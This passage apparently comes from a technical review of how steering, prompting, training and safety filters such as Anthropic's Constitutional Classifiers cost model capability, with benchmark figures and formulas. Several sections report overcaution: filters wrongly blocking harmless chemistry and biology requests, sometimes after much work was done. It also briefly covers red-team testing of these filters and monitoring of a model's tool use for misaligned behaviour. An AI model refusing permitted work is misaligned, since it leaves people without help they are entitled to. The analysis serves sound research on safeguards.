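The low average may overstate the damage done by well-chosen steering. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and appear to have averaged all their trials, including those at the highest strengths, where relevance approached zero. They also identify the prompted model as Llama 3.1 8B in the main text but as Llama-2-70B in an appendix, so small differences between steering and prompting deserve little weight.

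A prompt and a steering vector can also work well together. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) had 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used prompts, steering vectors or both to change the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of the summaries.

On the smallest Llama model, an encouraging prompt raised the sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, whereas steering beyond a strength of about 2 damaged it substantially. The models first invented facts to fit the requested tone, such as happy events the article did not mention, and then began to repeat words. Larger models were more robust, and prompting controlled them about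 as well as steering.

Combining steering with a prompt gave the best balance between control and quality because the prompt reduces how much steering a model needs. On Gemma 12B, moving sentiment halfway from neutral to the extreme took a steering strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt. A developer who adds a prompt without lowering the strength may lose this advantage. On one Qwen model, Braun and colleagues found that summaries overlapped less with the reference summaries when they combined the two methods than when they used steering alone, especially at strengths above 1. Sprejer and colleagues kept Auto Steer at its default strength when they added a prompt, so they did not test whether lowering it would reduce the loss of quality.

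Prompting has a clearer disadvantage when the aim is to remove a behaviour. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared prompting, LoRA and three steering methods on four models. They tested a base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, also trained to follow requests. They tried to make the models write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots, and to stop them producing toxic text.

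Prompting and LoRA were better than the three steering methods at introducing a concept, but all three steering methods were better at reducing toxicity. When steering introduced a concept into a base model's text, the text became much less fluent. One steered model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." On instruction-tuned models, steering barely introduced the concepts, and the text stayed fluent.

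A language model judged these results too, but Macocco and colleagues compared its scores with their own on 1,200 responses. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for the presence of the concept and 0.62 for fluency. This makes their ranking more trustworthy than one based on an unchecked judge.

The failure to steer instruction-tuned models seems to conflict with Auto Steer's strong effect on Llama. The difference may come from steering strength, since stronger steering might have introduced the concepts but also damaged the text. It may also come from the targets. A model can make almost any answer funnier, but when asked to describe a belief, it can write about carrots only by ignoring part of the request.

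### Rotating activations and keeping accuracy

The most favourable result for activation steering comes from *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025), which rotates activations instead of adding a vector. In their main experiments, Vu and Nguyen target refusal by rotating activations within a fixed plane defined by two perpendicular directions. The first, $b_1$, is the refusal direction, which they calculate from the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The second, $b_2$, reflects how that direction changes from layer to layer.

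If $p$ is the part of an activation $h$ that lies in this plane, steering to an angle $\theta$ produces

$$h' = h-p+\lVert p\rVert(\cos\theta\,b_1+\sin\theta\,b_2).$$

The rest of the activation and its overall length stay the same. The activation moves by at most $2\lVert p\rVert$, where $p$ is its component in the plane, so the change is small when $p$ is small, whereas adding a vector has no such limit.

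In the version Vu and Nguyen benchmarked, the program rotates an activation only if it already points somewhat towards refusal. They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at every 10 degrees around the circle, using shortened versions of six benchmarks. Accuracy generally stayed close to that of the unsteered models and sometimes exceeded it. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores fell on all the benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees. On arithmetic it often found the right answer but gave it in the wrong format, so its score fell more under strict scoring than under scoring that accepted the last number in the response.

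These results are encouraging but cannot rule out modest losses, because each benchmark had only 100 questions and a fall of five points could easily be chance. Vu and Nguyen cite low perplexity as evidence that the steered text stayed coherent, but Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and fluency, partly because repetitive text is easy to predict.

The most important difference from the Auto Steer experiment is probably that Vu and Nguyen tested behaviour and accuracy on different prompts. They measured refusal on harmful requests and accuracy on ordinary questions, whereas Auto Steer had to make the models funny or emotional while they answered the same questions that measured their accuracy. Activations on ordinary questions usually point away from refusal, so Vu and Nguyen's method would leave many of those activations unchanged. The method resembles the conditional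 steering that preserved most of Phi-3 Mini's accuracy, but it needs no separate classifier.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the choice of plane also mattered. When Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a plane defined by the refusal direction and the activation itself, accuracy fell sharply at most angles. They think this plane overlaps with directions the model uses for other purposes. Auto Steer's edits may have the same problem, since the model may also use the features that distinguish funny texts from serious ones to answer questions.

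How long the steering lasts could also matter. If Auto Steer intervenes at every token, as feature steering usually does, the brief steering tested in *One Token Can Be Enough* might reduce capability less.

A direct test would rotate a model's activations towards humour while it answers MMLU questions, and compare its score with the score it gets when a prompt makes it equally funny. Vu and Nguyen steered models towards various emotions, but they report benchmark results only for refusal.

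## Filters placed around a model

A filter leaves the main model's abilities intact and changes only what reaches the user. It estimates how likely a request or reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the filter may block the request, cut off the reply partway through or send the request to another model.

A filter can still make the product less useful. Every filter blocks some harmless requests by mistake. It also adds to computing costs, because it has to process traffic that is almost entirely harmless. When a second model takes over a blocked request, the user waits longer and may get a weaker answer.

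### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic trained from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The chemical weapons version permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping someone purify restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes example requests and replies for both kinds of topic, and a program rewords and translates them to add variety.

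Two classifiers then learn to tell the lists apart. One reads the user's request. The other reads the reply as the main model writes it, and after each token estimates the chance that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the reply stops there.

The final version of the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 extra refusals. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the filtered model blocked 95% of attempts to obtain forbidden chemical information, compared with 14% for the same model without the filter.

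The paper's best-known result comes from a different filter, a prototype that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. In more than 3,000 hours of testing, no outside participant obtained detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved filter with the same wider scope wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the figure for the chemical filter. Quoting the 3,000 hours beside the chemical filter's 0.38 points is misleading because the two figures describe different systems.

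### Why chemists lose more than the average user

Sharma and colleagues also tested the chemical filter on harmless chemistry. Of 1,000 real chemistry conversations, the model itself declined 3.6% and the filter blocked a further 3.4%. The share of exam questions the filter wrongly blocked rose sharply with difficulty, from 1.50% of MMLU's chemistry questions to 26.05% of GPQA's, which are at graduate level.

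The average rate of wrongful blocking, $\bar r$, depends on how much each group of users contributes to the traffic:

$$\bar r=\sum_g w_g r_g,$$

where $w_g$ is a group's share of all requests and $r_g$ is the rate at which the filter wrongly blocks that group. Suppose one request in a hundred resembled a GPQA chemistry question. Blocking 26% of them would add only 0.26 points to the average, and a developer looking at that average would see nothing alarming. GPQA is an exam, so 26% is not an estimate of what working chemists lose, but it does show how far a specialist's experience can differ from the typical user's.

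Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers made these mistakes because they were not capable enough in advanced chemistry. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions for the same level of protection, but they cost more to run.

### Cheaper filters in 2026

Anthropic's successor system uses less computation by examining most traffic only briefly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that it starts with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations that the main model has already produced. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

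If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and reply together. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single alarming word is less likely to stop a harmless reply.

Before putting the filter into service, the team ran it on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month as a "shadow deployment". The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares this filter with the earlier designs the team tested.

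| Filter design | Production traffic refused (%) | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 0.073 | 100.0 |
| One classifier reading request and reply together | 0.038 | 150.0 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The change of design cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073% for the last-generation design in the newer comparison to 0.05%. The paper also contrasts its 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of almost nine tenths, but the rest of that fall probably reflects other differences, such as where the researchers set the thresholds. The final design refuses slightly more than the two-classifier version but needs much less computing.

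The 3.5 in the table is relative to the old filter, whereas the 23.7% from 2025 was relative to the main model. If the old filter still used about a quarter as much compute as the main model, the new one would use under 1% as much. This conversion is rough because the filters in the two papers were built from different models and guarded different models.

The protection seems to have held up in about 1,700 hours of testing, during which participants found one serious weakness and no approach that worked on all eight target questions. It is less clear how often the system refuses harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged these requests more often than a separate classifier did. The second stage may correct many of these mistakes, but a refusal rate for all traffic cannot show whether it does.

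Google has adopted a similar arrangement. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe decides the clear cases, and a more expensive language model decides those that score between two thresholds. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on specialised processors that also surveys these filters, the language model handles about 8% of traffic, and the combination is more accurate than that model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, *Exstill* also reports that OpenAI now monitors every use of tools by GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, for signs of misaligned behaviour, and acknowledges a significant computing cost.

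### What "with fallback" means in a benchmark listing

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but adds filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter flags a request, a fallback can send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the user can still get an answer.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 with this mechanism switched on. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Anthropic had said that fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be right, since Anthropic's covers customers' sessions rather than benchmark tasks.

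The listing of Claude Opus 5.5 also carries the label "with fallback". Opus 5.5 has filters that can decline a request, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that another Claude model can usually answer it instead. The label therefore most likely means, as it did for Fable 5, that the score is for a combination of models and is higher than it would be if the evaluators had counted every declined task as a failure. How much higher depends on how many tasks the filters declined and how well the fallback model did on them. Fable 5's 8% is a poor guide to this, because Anthropic can set each model's filters differently.

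Fallback also affects cost and reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* notes that rerouted requests still count towards the customer's bill. If a developer has not set up a fallback, a blocked request returns a response that looks normal to software but carries a code marking it as a refusal. A program that ignores the code could process the refusal as an answer.

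A refusal can also come after much of the work is done. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, examined the newer Fable 5.1 in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*. The filters refused many biological requests, including some benign ones. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. Before such a refusal, it had typically written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. LatchBio recommends enabling a fallback model to avoid losing this work.

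### Separate scores for the model and the product

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, another evaluation company, scored Fable 5 in two ways. The first method let Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 declined, and the second counted those questions as failures. The overall Vals Index was 75.14% with the first method and 74.92% with the second, so it barely changed. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and the ranking from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about two fifths of the correct answers in the higher score.

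Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that the gap was also large for Fable 5.1 on some tests, this time with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

| Test | Score with fallback (%) | Score if fallback counts as failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29 | 54.33 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |

On SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two published scores imply that Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), and that 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%). Neither published score is close to 42%, but that figure is not a fair estimate of the model's ability either, because the unassisted tasks may have been easier.

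The underlying model and the filtered product need separate scores, the model because filters can fail and some customers may get access without them, and the product because it is what most people use. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on ProgramBench, a programming test, compared with 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's filters blocked these tasks, so a Fable customer with fallback to Opus 4.8 would have got that model's performance on them.

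An evaluator who wants both scores has to know which model produced each answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded switches between models in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search for them. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, now records the model behind every answer, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains. Inspect's automatic fallback works only through Anthropic's own service, so the same test run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud would ignore the fallback setting and could produce a lower product score.

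Knowing whether a filter or the model itself declined a request also helps developers reduce wrongful refusals, because changing a filter will not remove a refusal that the model learnt in training. Both kinds of refusal produce the same refusal code, but Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that a separate field identifies the classifier responsible for a block.

### Adjusting a filter, and opening access to defenders

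The strongest argument for filters is that developers can change them easily. Moving a threshold requires no training, and retraining a small classifier takes much less compute than retraining the main model. Sharma and colleagues found that they could reduce wrongful blocking by adding the affected topics to the permitted list and retraining the classifiers. Anthropic also changed Fable 5's safeguards for requests about developing advanced language models. In a revised system card, the document that describes a model's testing and safeguards, Anthropic says that these safeguards now trigger a fallback to an Opus model.

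The same flexibility makes measurements go out of date. A benchmark score for a filtered product reflects the filters in place on the day of the test, and a later adjustment could improve or worsen the results for biologists even if the model stays the same.

A developer can also switch a filter off for approved customers, but this restores only what the filter was blocking. OpenAI switches filters off in Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work. Sol without its system-level filters, which OpenAI offers as Daybreak Blue, responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers as Daybreak Red, responded to 95%.

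Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model had also learnt to refuse them. OpenAI designed the test around especially sensitive work, so the figures are not rates of wrongful refusal. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says that removing the filters does help with more routine defence, such as investigating an intrusion.

GPT-6 Astra has stricter limits because OpenAI considers it more dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model's safeguards as a combination of trained refusals, filters and later checks for misuse.

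The public version of OpenAI's Astra model will review code for security problems and repair them, but it declines more advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw can be used in an attack). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that a small group of testers got fuller access first and that wider access will follow through Daybreak. OpenAI accepts that the restrictions will also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

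In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate model for finding and confirming such flaws. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set, and tells security researchers to apply through Daybreak. For people outside the programme, Astra's score without its restrictions would be a poor guide to how much help they can get from Astra.

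## Why control can cost capability, and how far the cost can be predicted

A developer who knew why control methods reduce capability might be able to avoid the loss, or at least estimate it without running every test. Researchers have proposed several causes, which so far seem to differ from case to case.

| Case | Likely cause of the loss | Support for that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (InstructGPT) | The model forgot skills that the new training rarely used | Mixing in pretraining text reversed much of the loss |
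| Refusal training on reasoning models | The training answers were unlike the model's own | Rewriting them in the model's own words reduced the loss |
| Warmth training | Warmth and softened truth go together in human writing | Conjecture |
| Amplified features | Activations left their usual range, or the feature's direction also served other tasks | Losses grew steeply with strength, but nobody has separated the two causes |
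| Filters | A separate program withheld the answer | Certain, because filters work this way |

### Directions that serve several purposes

At each layer, a language model has a fixed list of numbers for each token, and it has to represent far more concepts than the list has numbers. Many researchers therefore think the directions for different concepts overlap. If the direction for refusal overlaps with one the model uses for arithmetic, steering along the refusal direction also disturbs the arithmetic one.

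Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a number. If steering changes an activation from $h$ to $x$, the collateral damage is

$$(x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text. The damage is large when the change lies along directions in which ordinary activations are large. For example, suppose an activation had only two entries, uncorrelated, with average squares of 100 and 1. Changing the first entry by one unit would then do 100 times as much damage as changing the second by the same amount.

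Researchers steered Qwen2.5-14B with two methods at a range of strengths. On each of six short benchmarks, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9, close to a perfect inverse relationship. This is limited evidence that collateral damage predicts accuracy, because damage rises and accuracy falls as steering gets stronger. Almost any measure of how strongly a method steers the model would correlate with accuracy in the same way. A better test would compare edits of equal size in different directions.

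The paper's own steering method, COAST, comes close to providing that test. It keeps the activation at its original length and looks for the new position that does the least collateral damage. For the same change in behaviour, it had an accuracy advantage of up to 20% over simply adding a vector. But the average accuracy of Slerp, an older method that also preserves length but ignores $\Sigma$, differed from COAST's by at most a third of a point on all four models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving length rather than from avoiding heavily used directions.

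### Activations outside their usual range

Preserving an activation's length may help because a model's later layers have learnt to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce. If steering creates an activation unlike any of those, the later layers may process it badly.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) offers a proof that steering almost never produces an activation that a prompt could also produce. This is weak evidence that steering does damage, because prompts produce separate points in a continuous space, and a steered activation can miss all of them by a tiny distance and still work well.

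The distance matters more, and it depends on the path that steering takes. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes experiments with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" The researchers fitted a curved surface to the model's normal activations. Steering along this surface changed the model's answers smoothly and in order, whereas steering in a straight line, as most methods do, pushed its output probabilities far from their normal patterns. If the days of the week lie around a ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the middle, where the model's activations do not normally fall.

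*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this explanation to further training. Xu and colleagues applied fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors to two models and multiplied each change by a factor $m$. For each prompt they prepared two answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They used the ratio of the probabilities that the model gave these answers to measure its preference, and the sum to measure what they call utility. With all three methods, utility peaked when $m$ was near zero and fell as the change grew in either direction.

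To explain the fall, they assume that an activation becomes less usable the further it moves from the usual range, according to

$$D(m)=\left(1+\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the point where the activation is closest to the usual range, and $L$ and $p$ control how quickly usability declines. The curves fit the measurements closely, with an $R^2$ (where 1 is a perfect fit) above 0.95 in most settings. However, $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ take separate values for positive and negative $m$, and the utility curve has two more adjustable numbers. With eight in total, the formula would fit most smooth humps, whatever caused them. Measured utility also falls when the model starts to prefer a third answer that is just as good.

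The explanation therefore has reasonable support for steering but remains a conjecture for further training. It also can't explain every loss. A system prompt asking for warmth made Qwen-32b less accurate, even though a prompt can't push activations outside the range that prompts produce.

### Forgetting

Further training changes weights that the model also uses for unrelated tasks, and data matching helps by keeping those changes small.

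*SafeSteer* (2026) describes a method in which a student model trains on its own answers under the guidance of a teacher, which is the same model steared along a refusal direction. The student learnt safer behaviour from the teacher, yet its activations on 300 general prompts almost coincided with the original model's, while the teacher's had moved far from them.

The comparison could miss changes that matter for particular tasks, because it uses a two-dimensional picture of the last layer at the last token of each prompt. "Forgetting" may also be too strong a word where a model has merely stopped using a skill.

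### Traits that occur together in human text

Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that warm models had learned from human writing to soften the truth, but their cold-style control showed only that tone mattered and could not establish why.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic text designed to improve alignment to a model's pretraining data improved its behaviour, with only a marginal effect on general capability. This makes it more plausible that a model can pick up a disposition from its earliest training text without losing much capability.

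Nobody seems to have tested the claim about warmth. A researcher could pretrain a small model on text in which warm people are as frank about facts as everyone else, and then fine-tune it to be warm. If the same fine-tuning made an ordinary model less accurate but not this one, that would be good evidence for the conjecture.

Knowing why a control method reduces capability isn't enough to predict the size of the loss. It takes no experiment to see that a filter loses useful answers by blocking them, but Anthropic's chemical weapons filter blocked far more of one set of harmless chemistry questions than of another.

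### A geometric tax rate

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a formula that could in principle predict the capability loss before any safety training. The formula applies to the activations at one layer. The safety direction $v^*$ is a unit vector pointing towards safer behaviour. Each capability has a direction $c_i$ in which a small change to the activation raises that capability's score fastest. These directions span the capability subspace $C$.

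The projection of $v^*$ onto $C$, written $P_Cv^*$, is the part of the safety direction that lies within the capability subspace. The tax rate is the square of its length:

$$\tau=\lVert P_Cv^*\rVert^2.$$

With a single capability, the tax rate is $\cos^2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the safety and capability directions. An angle of 30 degrees gives a rate of 0.75, and 60 degrees gives 0.25. At 90 degrees the rate is zero, so a developer can move the activation towards safety without affecting the capability.

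A tax rate of 0.25 can accompany either a gain or a loss in capability, so it isn't the fraction of capability that the model loses. Suppose training can move the activation by a distance of at most $B$. If the angle between the safety and capability directions is 60 degrees, moving the full distance along the safety direction raises capability by $B\cos 60^\circ$, or half of $B$, because the two directions point partly the same way. Capability falls only if the angle is greater than 90 degrees. At 120 degrees, for example, the tax rate is also 0.25, but the same move lowers capability by half of $B$.

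Squaring removes the sign, so the tax rate measures how strongly safety and capability are linked but not whether the link is harmful. Young writes that when $\tau=1$, any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. Under the paper's own formula, this is true only when the directions are opposed. At an angle of zero, safety and capability rise together. The paper's result on "negative tax" allows for such joint gains, but a developer using the rate would still have to check the sign separately.

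Young also derives the trade-off curve. For a change in capability $\Delta_C$, the greatest possible gain in safety is

$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

When the angle is 120 degrees and $B$ is 1, the developer can gain 0.87 units of safety without losing any capability. Giving up 0.25 units of capability raises the gain to 0.96, and giving up 0.5 raises it to the maximum of 1. The last part of the gain therefore requires by far the largest loss of capability per unit of safety. At 150 degrees, the developer can gain only 0.5 units of safety without losing capability, and reaching the maximum means giving up 0.87 units of capability.

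Phi-3 Mini showed a similar pattern: the last five-point increase in refusals reduced accuracy far more than the first 32 points did. This isn't a test of the theory, because many other explanations would also fit a curve of the same general shape.

### What the formula assumes

The formula relies on safety and capability each corresponding to straight directions in the model's activations. Young mainly treats safety as a single direction, citing evidence about refusal, although the definitions also allow several. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that evidence.

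The analysis also covers only small changes, averaged over many inputs. Larger changes may rotate the directions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a training method that estimates a capability subspace from small sets of reasoning, coding and truthfulness examples, and repeats the estimate during training because the geometry can shift. An angle measured before training may therefore be out of date by the end. Young's formula also takes the safety direction as given, so it can't be used to check whether that direction represents what the developer means by safety.

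Young tests none of the predictions on real models. The formula is consistent with several earlier results, including those from null-space training, but Young says this is not evidence, because any theory that allows everything from a full trade-off to independence would fit them too. For instance, Young attributes the large losses in *Safety Tax* to reasoning directions that lie close to the safety direction. Nobody measured the angles between these directions, and Young infers them from the losses they are supposed to explain.

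Researchers could test the tax rate properly with a fairly simple experiment. They would measure the safety direction and several capability directions in a model, rank the capabilities by tax rate, train the model for safety, and check whether capabilities with higher tax rates lost more. The closest existing result is discouraging, because Raj found only a weak correlation between angles and spillover from one behaviour to another. The angles between safety and capability might still be more useful.

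### Inherent trade-offs and crude methods

Young divides the tax rate into two parts. One arises because a model has a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated directions overlap by chance. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages $1/d$. With Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions, 100 unrelated capabilities would add only about 100/4,096, or 0.024, to the tax rate. Wider models would reduce this part, unless the number of capabilities grew as fast as the width.

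The other part would remain at any size, because safety and the capability depend on the same knowledge. This is the strongest argument that the trade-off is inherent. Much of what a chemist needs to know to make a medicine would also help someone make a poison. Persuasive writing and manipulation both require working out what the reader believes and how they might object. If the overlap is in the task itself, a better training method can't remove it. Xu and colleagues found a decline with fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors, which also suggests that the problem is not confined to one technique.

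But many of the measured losses don't come from shared knowledge. Amplifying Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature damaged its arithmetic, even though refusing to help with a weapon and doing arithmetic have no obvious knowledge in common. Nearly all of that loss disappeared when O'Brien and colleagues steered the model only on flagged prompts, which suggests that the trade-off was not inherent.

*Subspace Control* (2026) gives another reason to blame crude methods for lost usefulness. It describes a form of safety training that restricts each update to a small number of dominant directions. When updates could use 512 directions or more, the model became both less safe and less useful, so a gain in safety can't explain the lost usefulness.

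Better objectives can also help. Xu and colleagues designed SPLIT, which trains a control to strengthen the target concept while keeping both prepared answers likely. They scored responses from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. With steering vectors on a Gemma model, SPLIT scored 1.65, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier objective. But when they fine-tuned some of Gemma's weights directly, SPLIT scored slightly lower than that objective.

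Many newer steering methods also adapt to the input. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) lists methods that vary the steering strength, leave some dimensions unchanged, steer only on certain inputs or steer only at certain tokens. It also warns that nearly all evaluations of steering use a single prompt and response, so some of these improvements might not last through a long conversation.

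Crude methods probably explain most of the losses in arithmetic and general knowledge, and the inherent trade-off matters most where harmless and harmful requests require the same expertise. Young expects a similar division and counts translation among the skills that scaling should protect. But plain RLHF made even the largest InstructGPT model much worse at translating French. Results at one model size can't refute a predicted trend, but they show that a very large model can still lose a skill with no obvious connection to safety.

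### Predicting a feature's side effects before steering

The third premise of the argument for measurement was that nobody can yet predict the capability loss reliably enough to skip the test. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) challenges part of this premise by predicting which features will have the fewest side effects.

Duan chose 300 sparse autoencoder features in each of four models. Before steering with each feature, Duan measured how often and how strongly it was active, which other features were active with it, how similar its direction was to other features' directions, and how strongly that direction would affect the scores for the next token.

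Duan then steered with each feature on short passages from Wikipedia and measured two things. The first was stability, or whether the feature had the same kind of effect in different passages. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the next-token scores for passage $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over all $n$ passages, then the stability is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(\Delta\ell_i,\overline{\Delta\ell}\big).$$

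A stability of 1 means the feature always pushed the scores in the same direction. The second measure was the number of features in a later layer that changed noticeably. Fewer changes meant the effect was better contained.

Duan fitted a regression to predict these results from the statistics, excluding those on how strongly the feature was active, and tested it each time on features not used to fit it. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured results, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The gain is the average improvement, across eight measures of side effects, over a prediction based only on how often the feature was active.

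| Model | Stability | Later features changed | Gain over baseline | Best single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.39 | Similarity to other features (0.47) |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.42 | Direct effect on next-token scores (0.39) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 | Length of the vector that detects the feature (0.35) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.45 | Direct effect on next-token scores (0.46) |

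The predictions also beat a second baseline, which used only how strongly the feature was active, by 0.18 to 0.39. They are clearly better than guessing, but even the highest correlation, 0.63, accounts for only about 40% of the variation in rank.

The best predictor differed between models. In GPT-2, features whose directions resembled those of many others disturbed more of the later layer, as the idea of shared directions suggests. In Pythia and Llama, the direct effect on the next-token scores was a better predictor. In Gemma, the best predictor concerned stability, not the number of features changed. A rule learnt on one model could therefore fail on another.

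Duan next used the predictions to pick the most and least promising features, and steered with both groups on fresh passages. In GPT-2, the promising features were more stable and disturbed fewer later features for the size of their effect. In Pythia, the only gain was in stability. In Llama, the promising features disturbed about a quarter fewer later features for the size of their effect, but were not reliably more stable. In Gemma, they disturbed about 4% fewer and were no more stable. Each group had only 25 to 32 features.

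Some of these advantages also depended on the steering strength and the sparse autoencoder. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the promising features remained more stable, but the number of later features they disturbed was no longer significantly lower. In Llama, the promising features had disturbed fewer later features, but with an autoencoder four times as wide, their advantage was greater stability instead. A developer who changes the strength or the autoencoder may have to check the predictions again.

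### What prediction can replace

A developer could use Duan's method to decide which features to test first. An autoencoder like the one for Phi-3 Mini has far too many features to run a full set of benchmarks on each, so even a rough ranking would save a lot of work. Someone would still have to steer the same model with some of its features first, to give the regression data to learn from.

The method also predicts changes inside the model, not lost accuracy. A feature could disturb many others without changing any exam answers, or it could disturb only a few and still harm arithmetic because the model relies on those few. The method only ranks features, so it can suggest which of two is safer but not whether either is safe enough to use.

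The collateral damage that Nguyen and colleagues measured is closer to what a developer needs, because they compared it with benchmark accuracy. But they compared the two on only one model, and a developer would still need benchmark results to convert damage into points of accuracy.

Before prediction could replace testing, researchers would have to fix a method in advance and show that it predicts the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for models, behaviours, tasks and control strengths not used to develop it. Its errors would have to be smaller than the loss the developer will accept, and it would have to catch sudden failures, such as the collapse of Llama's arithmetic score after one small increase in strength. Neither Young's tax rate nor Duan's ranking has passed such a test, so the third premise still holds.

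## How to measure the cost of a control method

Nobody can yet predict how much a control method will reduce a model's capability, so a developer has to test for it by comparing versions of the model on the same questions. The result depends on which versions and tasks the developer chooses, how the answers are scored and how many questions there are.

Suppose a developer's model refuses too many harmless questions from nurses. The developer plans to steer it towards answering and wants to know what else will change.

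### The versions to compare

Researchers have to test the original model under the same conditions as the steered one rather than rely on a published score. Sheng and colleagues measured 96% on GSM8K for the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whereas Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, measured 19% for the same model. The difference most likely comes from the prompts or the scoring.

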